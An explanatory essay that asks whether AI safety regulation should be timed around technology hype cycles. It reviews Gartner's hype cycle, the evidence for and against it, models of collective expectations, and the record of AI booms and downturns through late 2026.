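# Timing AI safety regulation against boom and bust cycles in technology expectations

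## What rises and falls in a technology boom

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety rules are binding or official requirements meant to reduce the harm that AI could do. They might require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to report serious accidents to a regulator. Many people believe that excitement about a new technology comes in waves. If this is true of AI, supporters and opponents of safety rules face the practical question of whether legislatures should pass them at the peak, in the slump, or regardless of either.

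The best-known model of technology booms and busts is the hype cycle, in which expectations of a technology rise to a peak, collapse, and recover to a lasting level. It comes from Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on which technologies to buy and when.

### Gartner's curve

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, introduced the hype cycle in 1995. According to an Irish Times interview with her colleague Mark Raskino, *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, Fenn had noticed that interest in a new technology would rise and then fall, and that the technology would often drop out of sight, then start to reappear a year or two later. She was writing for corporate buyers, and *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) summarizes her lesson for them in two warnings: don't invest in a technology just because other people are hyping it, and don't ignore one just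 because it has fallen short of early hopes.

The curve has five stages. It starts with the Innovation Trigger (formerly the Technology Trigger in Gartner's terms), such as a breakthrough or a public demonstration that attracts attention, usually before anyone can buy a working product. Press coverage then carries the technology up to the Peak of Inflated Expectations, where start-ups crowd in with expensive first-generation products and most large companies watch without buying. The products disappoint, press coverage turns negative, and the technology slides into the Trough of Disillusionment. Suppliers fail or merge, and journalists lose interest except for an occasional cautionary story, while the surviving firms keep fixing their products. On the Slope of Enlightenment, more and more users work out what the technology is good for. Linden and Fenn put adoption at well under 5 percent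 of the potential market at the foot of the slope, and at roughly 30 percent by the start of the last stage, the Plateau of Productivity, when mainstream use takes off.

Gartner has given several estimates of how long a hype cycle lasts. Linden and Fenn allowed five to eight years for a normal technology, two to four for a fast one, and one or two decades for a slow one. Raskino told The Irish Times that a cycle could last 10 to 30 years. The guide that accompanies Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024) gives three to five years as common. A legislator planning around the slump would get very different dates depending on which estimate they used.

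The odd shape, a hump followed by a gentler climb, is the sum of two simpler curves. One is a bell: enthusiasm swells, turns to disappointment and subsides. The other is an S, which traces technical maturity. The technology works badly for a long time, then improves quickly, then levels off as further gains get harder. If b(t) is the height of the bell at time t and s(t) the height of the S, the hype cycle is

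h(t) = b(t) + s(t).

Early on, s is close to zero, so the sum looks like the bell. Later the bell is close to zero, and nearly all the height comes from the S. A trough appears in between only if enthusiasm falls faster than maturity rises for a while. If a technology matures early enough, the sum may never dip. This fits Linden and Fenn's account of instant messaging and text messages, whose performance took off so early that they came into ordinary use without a peak or a trough.

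Gartner's analysts have described the S-curve in different ways. Raskino described it as the spread of use, with a long tail of early adopters before the numbers ramp up, while Linden and Fenn attributed the later part of the curve to performance and adoption together. Neither adoption nor performance shares a natural unit with enthusiasm, so adding the curves explains the shape of a drawing, but nobody could do it with data without first deciding how much enthusiasm equals how much maturity.

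The hype cycle's vertical axis has also been defined inconsistently. The chart in Linden and Fenn's report labels it "Visibility", while Gartner's current guide defines it as a measure of expectations. Raskino told The Irish Times that he and his colleagues had decided visibility was only a symptom, and that they meant people's belief in the "future expected value" of the thing. The choice matters because the two can move in opposite directions. When a product fails in public, many people hear about it and most of them think less of it, so visibility rises as expectations fall. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, count this inconsistency as a weakness of the model. They add that academic research on the hype cycle has mostly used measures of visibility, such as patents, press coverage and media searches.

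According to Linden and Fenn, Gartner's analysts place a technology on the chart by consensus judgment, relying on the volume of hype while the technology is young and on its maturity and adoption later. Raskino listed stock market activity, media citations and clients' enquiries among the inputs. A technology's position can therefore combine what people believe, what they talk about and what they pay for.

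### Expectations, attention, investment and capability

Commentary on AI makes the same blend, usually without noticing. Four quantities need separate names.

Expectations are what people believe a technology will do. Shi and Herniman distinguish them from perceptions, which in older theories of how innovations spread come from the experience of people who have already adopted the product. Expectations form earlier and carry great weight while performance data are scarce and investors or officials have little else to go by. Attention is how much notice the public, the press or a government gives a subject, and researchers measure it by counting articles, searches or hearings, or by polling. Investment is the money people commit, whether to buy a stake in a start-up or to build a data center. Capability is what the technology can do now.

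The stock market in late 2026 shows how far these can diverge. On November 20, the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy share index, fell 5.28 percent and lost all its gains for the year, according to AFP's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). On December 4, it fell another 2.37 percent, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 7.81 percent. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) attributes the December falls to a report by the news site Semafor that Nvidia would miss a deadline for filing its accounts, and to weak revenue at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before and nearly 20 percent under its internal target.

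Falling prices did not make any AI model worse, and capability was, if anything, rising. OpenAI had just released a newer model, GPT-6.2, though to a muted response. Senators were also still interested in the industry, and had questioned Nvidia's chief executive the day before about the suspected diversion of its chips.

Share prices are hard to place among the four quantities. A share price reflects the profits buyers expect a company to earn, and only indirectly what they expect of the technology. A model could get much better while competition eliminated the profit from selling it. Prices also react to things unrelated to AI, such as interest rates. On the same December Friday, Xinhua reported, traders saw a roughly 95 percent chance of an interest-rate rise the following week. And AI companies' shares do not all move together. *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic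 closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that shares in the firms that supply AI's computing power fell on a day in November when shares in Anthropic, a leading developer of AI models, rose.

Investment and expectations can also move in different directions. Mathis (2026) wrote in *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* that Wall Street still believed AI would transform the economy, even as investors were pulling back funding. In the same month, Gartner (2026) wrote that AI investment "remains strong" but that the value companies got from it was uneven. Both statements can be true, since Gartner was writing about the businesses that use AI and Mathis about the people who finance it.

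A downturn is a sustained fall in expectations, attention or investment, and lawmakers learn little from the word unless someone specifies which of the three has fallen.

### What can happen to a rule

A rule is adopted when a body with the power to do so makes it official. Its duties often begin months or years later, and officials or legislators can delay them by pushing back the starting date. Delay is one form of erosion, which weakens a rule without formally removing it. Other forms are exemptions, an underfunded regulator, and enforcement so lax that companies stop worrying about it. Repeal formally removes a rule, while replacement substitutes a new one that may be weaker or stricter. Counting every replacement as a repeal will therefore sometimes record a stronger protection as a lost one.

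A rule can also end without anyone voting against it. Some statutes contain a sunset clause, which ends the rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

How easily any of this happens depends on the kind of rule. The table uses American institutions because the differences are sharp there.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature, normally with the signature of the president or governor | The legislature, by passing another statute; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional |
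| Executive order | A president or governor, acting alone | The same official or any successor, acting alone; the legislature, by statute; a court |
| Agency rule | A regulator, using powers that a statute gives it | The regulator, by going through rulemaking again; the legislature; a court |
| Voluntary commitment | A company, sometimes at a government's request | The company |

A federal statute is hard to pass and, for the same reasons, hard to repeal. Both houses of Congress have to agree, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president can veto the result. State statutes face a further risk because Congress can override them with a federal law. Executive orders are much easier to undo, since a new president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature on the first day in office.

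A US agency that wants to repeal a rule must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its decision, which can take years. The Supreme Court held in 1983, in a case about airbags and automatic seat belts, that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for rescinding a rule. Congress can repeal recent rules more quickly. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, simple majorities in both houses can strike down a recent rule if the president agrees, and the agency may not then issue another that is substantially the same.

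Voluntary commitments are not safety rules in the sense used above, because a company can withdraw from them without anyone's permission. Governments often announce them as if they were rules. A company that withdraws may be embarrassed, and a regulator might pursue it for deceiving customers if it kept advertising the commitment.

Even if a statute is protected against repeal, Congress can weaken it by cutting the budget of the agency that enforces it, and that may be enough for the people who wanted the statute gone.

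### The argument about timing

Some policy advice already assumes that a bust is possible and asks what to do beforehand. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse demands for public money if the AI market collapses. The popular argument about safety rules also looks ahead to a collapse, but it makes a prediction about the rules themselves. It needs four claims to hold:

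1. The hype cycle is real. Expectations of new technologies do typically rise, collapse and recover.
2. AI is on it, at a point where the collapse is still to come or has only just begun.
3. Rules follow the cycle. Governments adopt them when excitement is high and lose interest when it fades.
4. Rules passed at the top fall with it. Once expectations collapse, governments repeal or weaken what they adopted.

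To claim that the cycle is real is to claim that expectations rise and fall predictably enough to support a forecast. In *The hype cycle model*, a review of the research, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) gave the model's "proclaimed capacity to forecast technological development" as their reason for checking it against evidence.

People who agree that AI is on the curve still disagree about where. Gartner's 2025 chart for AI placed generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in the Trough of Disillusionment, as BigDATAwire (2025) reported, which would put the peak in the past. But in November 2026 Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, was still warning that the AI bubble could burst. He argued from history that periods of rapid innovation and massive investment reach a turning point, according to Anadolu Agency's *Former Wall Street regulator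 warns AI bubble could burst, trigger recession* (2026). Both could be right, since Gensler's warning is about investment and Gartner's chart is about expectations. In 2003, Linden and Fenn listed AI among the "phoenix" technologies, which go through enthusiasm and disillusionment repeatedly. On that view, AI has no single peak around which a legislature could time regulation.

The claim that rules follow the cycle in expectations also depends on public attention, because legislators take up subjects that voters and newspapers are talking about. In political science, Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle describes how public concern about a problem rises and fades in five stages. Attention and expectations might rise and fall together, but they might not, since an accident can bring a technology to the top of the news just as buyers are giving up on it.

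The last claim is that rules passed at the peak of a boom are repealed or eroded when expectations fall. The advice to advocates of regulation depends on whether this is true. If governments adopt rules only when excitement is high but then keep them, advocates should hurry, because a missed chance may not return for years and a law they win will outlast the excitement. If the rules are instead lost or weakened as expectations fall, a law passed at the peak achieves much less, and advocates would do better to wait for a later opening or work on the kind of rule that is hardest to undo.

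## Whether technologies follow the hype cycle

In its weakest form, the claim that technologies follow the hype cycle means that people tend to expect too much of a new technology at first. The full model adds that expectations then collapse and later recover, and Gartner attaches a rough timetable. A legislator's plan to pass a law before the collapse depends on collapses being common. A plan to wait for calmer conditions afterwards also depends on expectations recovering, and both plans require some idea of the dates.

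### Following technologies through Gartner's charts

Dedehayir and Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases. If the model holds, a technology should move along the curve from one year's chart to the next. Instead, they found what they called "incongruences" connected with Gartner's reports. They kept the idea of hype and proposed that researchers look for a peak, a disappointment and a recovery within older life cycle models, such as the S-curve of adoption, without necessarily using Gartner's curve.

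Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, ran a less formal check in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), which he wrote after finding no existing retrospective of Gartner's charts. Some technologies on the first chart, from 1995, had become too common to remark on, such as object-oriented programming, a way of organizing software. The public had forgotten "emergent computing". Speech recognition had looked nearly finished but took decades longer to mature.

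Mullany reviewed all seventeen of Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. He concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" (quoted on the blog Velcro City). Gartner had also failed to spot most of the period's important technologies early in their adoption. Mullany's employer, Icon Ventures, published a summary that answered "Not that well" to the question of how Gartner's predictions had held up.

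Mullany attributed the hype cycle's reputation to faulty memory. People forget technologies that failed, such as emergent computing, but are surrounded by the ones that succeeded. Someone who remembers the dot-com crash and now shops online has a vivid example of a recovery. People also unconsciously remember their own predictions as more accurate than they were.

*Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, a 2024 article in The Economist, extended Mullany's work. It used Gartner's placements and its own calculations to trace what it called breakthrough technologies over time. It estimated that "perhaps a fifth" went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, six in ten did not rise again.

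### How often expectations collapse and recover

Combining The Economist's two estimates gives a rough figure for how often technologies collapse at all. Let q be the share of all technologies that enter the trough. If six in ten of these never recover, four in ten do, so the share of all technologies that fall and recover is 0.4q. Suppose this is the same fifth that completes the path. Then

0.4q = 0.2, and q = 0.5.

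Out of 100 technologies, 50 would enter the trough, and 20 of those would recover. The other 50 would never enter it. Some would succeed without a collapse, and others would fade away without exciting many people.

The calculation assumes that both estimates describe the same population and that every technology that leaves the trough becomes widely adopted. The second assumption is doubtful, because a technology might recover and then settle into a small niche. If only half of the recovered technologies reached widespread use, the equation would become 0.4 × 0.5 × q = 0.2, and q would be 1, meaning that every technology passes through the trough. The published figures are therefore consistent with either half or all technologies passing through the trough, depending on what counts as a recovery.

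"Perhaps a fifth" is also a rough estimate. If the true share were 15 percent, the original equation would put 37.5 percent of technologies in the trough, and if it were 25 percent, 62.5 percent. A technology that was still in the trough in 2024 might recover later, as AI has done more than once. Counting such cases as permanent failures would make recovery look rarer than it is.

Even a reliable value of q would not tell a legislator during a boom how likely a technology at the peak is to collapse. That chance depends on how many technologies reach a peak. Suppose 50 of every 100 technologies enter the trough, all of them after a peak. If all 100 reach a peak, the chance of a collapse from there is 50 percent. If only 60 do, the chance is 50 in 60, or about 83 percent. The Economist did not publish the share of technologies that reach a peak.

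The estimate for recovery is more useful, because it starts from technologies already in the trough. It contradicts a popular use of the model, which is to reassure people after a crash. Gerard's essay on the hype cycle describes how promoters of Bitcoin and blockchains (shared digital ledgers) used the curve to present falling interest as a stage on the way to success. Gerard points out that during the trough there is no evidence yet that the technology will recover. If The Economist's estimate is roughly right, a technology in the trough probably won't recover.

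### Different shapes

Railways in 19th-century Britain fit the hype cycle well. According to The Economist, even sober investors such as Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill bought railway shares, the market crashed, and the companies then used the money they had raised to connect the country. The internet also fits, since investors were euphoric in the 1990s and 135 big dot-com companies failed in the crash of 2000. By then, telecoms firms had laid the fiber-optic cables that later carried internet traffic.

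Both stories are about investment. The number of people online kept growing while internet shares collapsed, so a chart of users would have shown no trough. The Economist switches to counting users when it argues that social media avoided the cycle, citing steady user growth, but by that measure the internet avoided it too.

Observers disagree about whether cloud computing, in which companies rent computing power over the internet instead of owning the machines, followed the hype cycle. The Economist says it succeeded "in a pretty straight line", without euphoria or a bust. But Gartner's 2014 chart put it in the trough alongside virtual reality, according to The Register (2014). Perhaps corporate buyers were disappointed while usage continued to climb. Anyone counting hype cycles would still have to decide whether to include cloud computing.

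The same 2014 chart illustrates how little a technology's position on the curve indicates about what follows. Gartner placed consumer 3D printing and wearable technology together at the peak, both heading for the trough. Ten years later, The Economist listed a 3D printer in every home among the ideas that had not come back, but wearable devices such as smartwatches had become ordinary consumer goods.

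Engineers sometimes keep developing a technology after the public loses interest. Ruef and Markard (2010), in *What happens after a hype?*, studied stationary fuel cells, which generate electricity and heat for buildings through a chemical reaction. Attention to them rose and then fell sharply, but innovation continued. An official judging the field by its newspaper coverage would have dismissed it while people were still working to improve the product.

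In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compare such patterns in internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at temperatures well above those that older superconductors need. The three technologies have fared very differently. Internet telephony is now so common that few callers notice it. Gene therapy suffered a severe setback when a patient died in an American trial in 1999, and regulators approved important treatments only many years later. High-temperature superconductors greatly excited physicists in the late 1980s but still have mostly specialized uses.

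Van Lente and colleagues concluded that hype patterns vary widely, partly because people hold expectations at several levels. Someone can lose faith in a project without losing faith in its field, or in the larger hope that the field serves. A failed gene therapy trial, for example, does not refute the idea that doctors could treat inherited disease by changing genes. These broader beliefs protect some fields from a disappointment better than others.

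There is also some direct evidence of hype cycles in expectations themselves. Shi and Herniman describe a study by Alkemade and Suurs (2012) of biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, which analyzed several thousand public statements about what the fuels would do. It found signs of hype-cycle dynamics in all three biofuel technologies it examined. This is better evidence than a count of newspaper articles because the statements are closer to a measure of belief, but it comes from a single industry in one country over nine years.

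### Problems of measurement

These disagreements start with whether the vertical axis measures visibility or expectations. Visibility can rise while expectations fall, so the same week could be a peak on one chart and the start of a trough on another. Researchers usually rely on what they can count. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) gives web traffic and event attendance as examples, and argues that these often miss what users feel and expect at the time. It proposes scoring the mood of social media posts on a continuous scale and tracking it over time. That would at least distinguish praise from complaint, although people who post about a technology may not resemble those who buy or regulate it.

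Technologies also change their names. Linden and Fenn reported that grid computing (linking many computers to work on one problem) had split into commercial and scientific versions, and that machine learning had merged with statistical regression to become data mining. Other technologies are absorbed into larger products. A researcher following names through the annual charts would see all of these vanish. A name can vanish because the technology failed, succeeded or was relabeled, so there are several possible explanations for the disappearances from later editions that Gerard complains about.

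A technology can be at more than one point on the hype cycle at once, even when its name stays the same. Linden and Fenn suggested that speech recognition might be climbing the slope in call centers while it was still in the trough on desktop computers. Gartner also draws separate charts for different industries, and the same technology may be at a different point on each. An average across these uses may not describe any of them.

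Gartner's charts are biased in favor of the model. Each chart has one curve, and the analysts must put every technology somewhere on it, so they cannot record that a technology is rising steadily with no peak in sight. The data can show departures from the curve only as skipped stages, stalls, late entries and disappearances. Gerard gives the example of the smartphone, which entered the charts in 2006 on the upward slope without ever having appeared at the peak. Few technologies travel the full curve even on charts biased this way, which is stronger evidence against the model than the same result from independent data would be.

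Gartner sells these charts. According to WHYY's *Believe the hype*, the full version of the report cost $7,500, and the analyst Hung LeHong said most buyers were entrepreneurs, large companies and perhaps hedge funds. Such a firm wants its predictions to come true, but it also benefits from a simple and memorable picture. Outsiders can't easily check where a technology sits on the chart, because analysts place it by consensus and not by a published formula.

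The charts may also influence what they measure. The Register called the trough "the place every vendor dreads". If buyers postpone a purchase because Gartner has put a technology in the trough, sales will fall and the placement will look correct. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) notes that some scholars regard the hype cycle as a folk theory, a belief that practitioners share and act on whether or not anyone has shown it to be true. Folk theories can be partly self-fulfilling. An investor who believes that crashes always follow booms has a reason to sell early, and if enough investors do so, they can cause a crash.

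Selecting technologies that are already famous also distorts the evidence. Gartner profiles about 2,000 technologies and frameworks a year and selects a short list of "must-know" ones for its main chart. If attention to each technology fluctuated at random and analysts picked those with the most attention this year, most would get less next year, because an unusually high value is more likely to be followed by a lower one (regression to the mean). The chart would then appear to show peaks followed by declines even though no cycle existed. A fair test would choose technologies before they became famous and follow all of them, including those that never became famous.

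Finally, almost any result can fit the model. Besides the fast technologies that skip the peak and trough and the phoenixes that repeat the cycle, Linden and Fenn described "ghost" technologies, which could sit in the trough for years before they became obsolete or re-emerged, and others that could become "extinct" before the plateau. Gerard treats Gartner's category for technologies that will never reach the plateau as a late admission, made in 2018, but Linden and Fenn had conceded the point fifteen years earlier. These exceptions make the model more realistic, but they also mean that a technology can skip the collapse, repeat it, never emerge from it or die, and still fit what Gartner had described.

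### What could produce the curve

Linden and Fenn attributed the hype cycle to psychology. They wrote that most technologies conform to it because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology". Several researchers have since built mathematical models to see whether people influencing one another could produce such a curve.

Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2019), in *Opinion formation dynamics*, imagine a public pool of information about an innovation. Each piece of information enters the pool as enthusiastic and turns skeptical if it waits too long to be read. A limited number of experts read the pieces, always taking the one that has waited longest. They return enthusiastic pieces to the pool as new and discard skeptical ones. The wait represents the time it takes for a technology's flaws to become apparent. Collective enthusiasm is the number of pieces in the pool.

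In an invented example of the model, 10 new pieces arrive each month, the experts read 20 a month, and a piece turns skeptical after waiting six months. At first the experts return everything, so the pool grows by 10 a month. After a year it holds 120 pieces, and a new arrival waits 120 ÷ 20 = 6 months. Pieces that arrive after this will turn skeptical, but the experts won't reach them for another six months, by which time the pool has grown to 180. The experts then discard 20 a month while only 10 arrive, so the pool shrinks.

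The same delay prolongs the decline. At month 24 the pool is back to 120, and new arrivals will again be read before they turn skeptical. But the experts are still working through the old ones, so the pool keeps shrinking until month 30, when it holds 60, and then starts to grow again. The technology has not changed during these 30 months, and enthusiasm overshot and collapsed because people were acting on old information.

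In this simple version, the pool would climb back to 180 and repeat the pattern indefinitely, which looks more like Linden and Fenn's phoenix technologies than the standard hype cycle. Hashemi and colleagues left out technical maturity because they wanted to study the human part of the curve. They also worked on detecting the start of a collapse as early as possible without too many false alarms. Anyone timing a law by the peak has the same difficulty, because a more sensitive alarm gives more warning but goes off more often when nothing is wrong.

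Other models include the technology itself. *Modeling Hype* describes one in which media coverage inflates expectations beyond what a product can do, and disappointment temporarily slows adoption. Adoption also affects how much companies reinvest, and reinvestment helps the technology improve. In preliminary simulations, expectations overshoot and adoption later recovers as capability rises. The depth and timing of the disillusionment depend heavily on how strongly the media respond, how slowly people adjust their expectations and how quickly companies learn. Since these would differ from one technology to another, the model gives no reason to expect a standard timetable.

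*A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) presents an earlier, simpler model for technologies that come mainly from scientific research. It also produces curves like Gartner's. The model matched publication data on organic light-emitting diodes, now common in phone screens, "at least at a qualitative level", meaning the shape was about right. This is weak evidence for the model, because many different equations produce a curve that rises and then falls.

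*Mirage of maturity* (Akiyama, Long and Yoshida, 2026) found that social dynamics alone can generate the whole hype cycle, including the recovery. Gartner attributes the first rise to hype and the second mainly to better performance and growing adoption. If the paper is right, the second rise can happen without either.

This may sound odd, but a much simpler example than theirs shows how it is possible. Let a technology's true worth be 50 on some scale, and let it stay at 50 forever. Expectations E start at zero. Each year people do two things. They follow the trend, adding 0.6 of the previous year's change, and they correct half of the gap between their expectations and the true worth:

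E(next year) = E + 0.6 × (last year's change in E) + 0.5 × (50 − E).

| Year | Expectations | True worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 52.5 | 50 |
| 4 | 68.0 | 50 |
| 6 | 49.3 | 50 |
| 8 | 43.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 50.2 | 50 |

Expectations rise well above the technology's true worth because people follow the trend, then fall below it for the same reason, and then recover. After year 10 they vary by a couple of points before settling at 50. Someone who saw only the middle column might infer that the technology had disappointed its users around year 6 and improved after year 8, although it never changed.

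A recovery in mood therefore need not show that a technology has matured. One kind of model produces a recovery only if the technology improves, and another produces it without any improvement, so the shape of the curve isn't enough to distinguish them. A model that can produce the curve also doesn't prove that the same process was behind any historical case, and the railways did lay more track after their crash. Finding out whether a technology has improved requires testing what it does or counting who is using it successfully. The same is true after a fall in mood, as the fuel cells showed.

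### The case for a looser version

Gartner's curve is easier to defend if it isn't treated as a law. Fenn has described it as "an observation" that enthusiasm ran ahead of reality and disappointment followed when people found the work harder than expected (quoted in Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle*, 2022). Linden and Fenn's boldest generalization was likewise about these two phases, which they said most technologies would inevitably go through. Their advice to buyers doesn't require a fixed schedule either. A company can sensibly ignore the crowd at the peak and watch unfashionable technologies even if most of them never recover.

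There are good reasons to expect some overshoot. Early on, nobody has much evidence about what a technology will do, and the people who know most about it are often trying to sell it. Selection adds to the overshoot. Suppose investors make honest but inaccurate estimates of a hundred technologies and put their money into the ten that look best. Some of the ten will be there only because someone overestimated them, so on average the ten will disappoint, even if the estimates for the whole hundred were right on average. Economists call a version of this the winner's curse, because the winning bidder in an auction tends to have overpaid.

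The hype cycle has had some success as a warning. Gartner was right, for example, to be wary of consumer 3D printing in its 2014 chart. A fair assessment should also count the collapses that Gartner predicted but that never came. The firm publishes around a hundred charts a year, so it would have some striking successes even if its method were poor.

Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that the evidence is "vibe-based data" and that it is hard to say anything definitive about it. That caution applies to the critics' numbers as well as to Gartner's. The evidence still counts heavily against a regular cycle with a dependable recovery, since Mullany and The Economist both found that most technologies don't complete one. It is still plausible that unusually high expectations are more often too high than too low. Someone drafting a law during a boom could use this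 to discount the most extravagant promises, but could not use it to predict whether or when a collapse would come.

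## The booms and downturns of AI

People have declared AI's collapse more often than that of most technologies. Historians usually count two long downturns before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and commentators have announced several shorter ones since. For each, it is useful to know what fell, how far, and whether the technology stopped improving.

### The AI winters

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply. The first followed confident predictions such as that of Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1966, a committee advising the US government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most American funding for it ended. In Britain, the mathematician James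 Lighthill told the Science Research Council in 1973 that no part of AI had yet had the impact its researchers had promised. The council then withdrew support from all but a few universities. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, also became less willing to fund open-ended work and did not renew a five-year program on speech understanding that ended in 1976.

Research continued with less funding. During the 1970s, a Stanford group built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 test, outside experts rated its prescriptions at least as highly as those of Stanford's specialists.

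The next boom was in expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN was an early example. In the early 1980s companies bought these systems along with expensive computers designed to run them. Japan's government started a ten-year project to build machines that could reason and converse, and DARPA responded with a large program of its own. But expert systems were costly to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. The market for the specialized computers collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could do the same job for less, and DARPA cut its AI spending soon after. Japan's project ended in 1992 far short of its goals.

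Researchers did some of the field's most important work in these years. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, and by 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs had used it to read handwritten zip codes. Today's language models are still trained with backpropagation. Funding and expectations fell in both winters, and some researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in grant applications, but an official who concluded from this that the technology had stalled would have been wrong.

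### Attention, money, expectations and capability since ChatGPT

The record is much better for recent years. The table gives one series for each of the four quantities and adds revenue as a check on investment. The attention figures come from the Pew Research Center's polls of American adults. The expectations come from surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, which asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems compiled by the research institute Epoch AI.

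| Quantity | Measure | Series |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | US adults who had heard "a lot" about AI | 26% in 2022, 33% in 2023, 47% in 2025 |
| Investment | Worldwide spending on AI, by Gartner's estimate | $1.76 trillion in 2025, about $2.7 trillion forecast for 2026 |
| Revenue | OpenAI's annualized revenue | About $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024, over $20 billion in 2025, $50 billion in November 2026 |
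| Expectations | Year by which researchers gave even odds of the milestone | 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey |
| Capability | Best score on FrontierMath | Under 2% in November 2024, 40% at the end of 2025, 94% in September 2026 |

All of these moved toward a boom. Gartner (2026) forecast in January that AI spending would grow by 44 percent this year to $2.52 trillion, more than half of it on infrastructure. By September it had raised the forecast to $2.7 trillion (Kitson 2026, *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*). These estimates are very broad, since they include servers, chips, consulting and ordinary software with AI features.

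Yearly figures can hide a slump of a few weeks or months, which is about how long each downturn declared since ChatGPT's release lasted.

### The downturns of 2024 and 2025

In June 2024, analysts at Goldman Sachs and the venture capital firm Sequoia asked how AI could earn back what companies were spending on it. Nvidia's shares fell about 27 percent between mid-June and early August. AI was only part of the reason, because weak American employment figures and a sudden rise in the yen pushed down shares around the world. Nvidia's shares were back at a record high by mid-October. Meanwhile, in late July, Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In September, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that the full o1 model solved 74 percent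 of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American olympiad team, compared with 12 percent for its previous model.

Companies that had bought AI were also losing patience. Campus Technology's *Gartner Predicts Wave of Abandoned AI Projects* (2024) reported Gartner's forecast that by the end of 2025, firms would drop at least 30 percent of generative AI projects after the trial stage.

The fall of January 27, 2025 had nearly the opposite cause. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released R1, a free model that performed about as well as o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek also said that the final training run for R1's underlying model cost less than $6 million. Investors worried that AI developers would need fewer chips than they had thought. Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value in a day, or nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss by any company in American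 history. It recovered almost all of this by late February, though a wider market fall over tariffs then delayed a new record until June. Investors had lowered the profit they expected Nvidia to make, but AI capability had just risen, which caused the panic, and attention soared as DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart. Planned investment also rose, and within two weeks Alphabet and Amazon announced capital spending of about $75 billion and $100 billion for the year.

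By May, surveys were showing the disappointment among business customers. Quagliotto, in *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment*, cited S&P Global figures showing that the share of companies abandoning most of their generative AI pilots had risen to 42 percent, from 17 percent a year earlier. This figure counts companies, so it isn't a test of Gartner's forecast, which was about projects. Consumer use, however, was growing. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, twice as many as in February. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, called the gap between what models could do and what companies had managed to do with them a "capability overhang".

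GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed people mainly because they had expected so much of it. Many users preferred the older model it replaced, which OpenAI restored for paying customers within days. Later that month, Altman said investors were overexcited about AI, and a widely shared report from an MIT group found that 95 percent of the organizations it studied were getting no return from generative AI. Technology shares slipped for a few days. But OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March to $500 billion in October, and GPT-5 was a clear improvement on earlier models. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, estimated that GPT-5 could succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's best model that spring.

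Warnings of an AI bubble increased in the autumn of 2025. In October, the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund warned of a sharp correction, and 54 percent of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey said AI shares were in a bubble. The Nasdaq fell about 8 percent between late October and November 20. The S&P 500, a broader index, fell about 5 percent and was at a record again by December 11. During the same weeks, Google released Gemini 3 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated that Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours about half the time.

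AI capability did not fall in any of these episodes, and their effects on the markets were brief. The longest-lasting drop was in business customers' satisfaction. Total funding was never cut, which is the only change that would have resembled an AI winter.

### What forecasters had expected

If AI had been at a peak of inflated expectations, forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 should have turned out too high. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked such forecasts against 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. What they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen within six to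 18 months.

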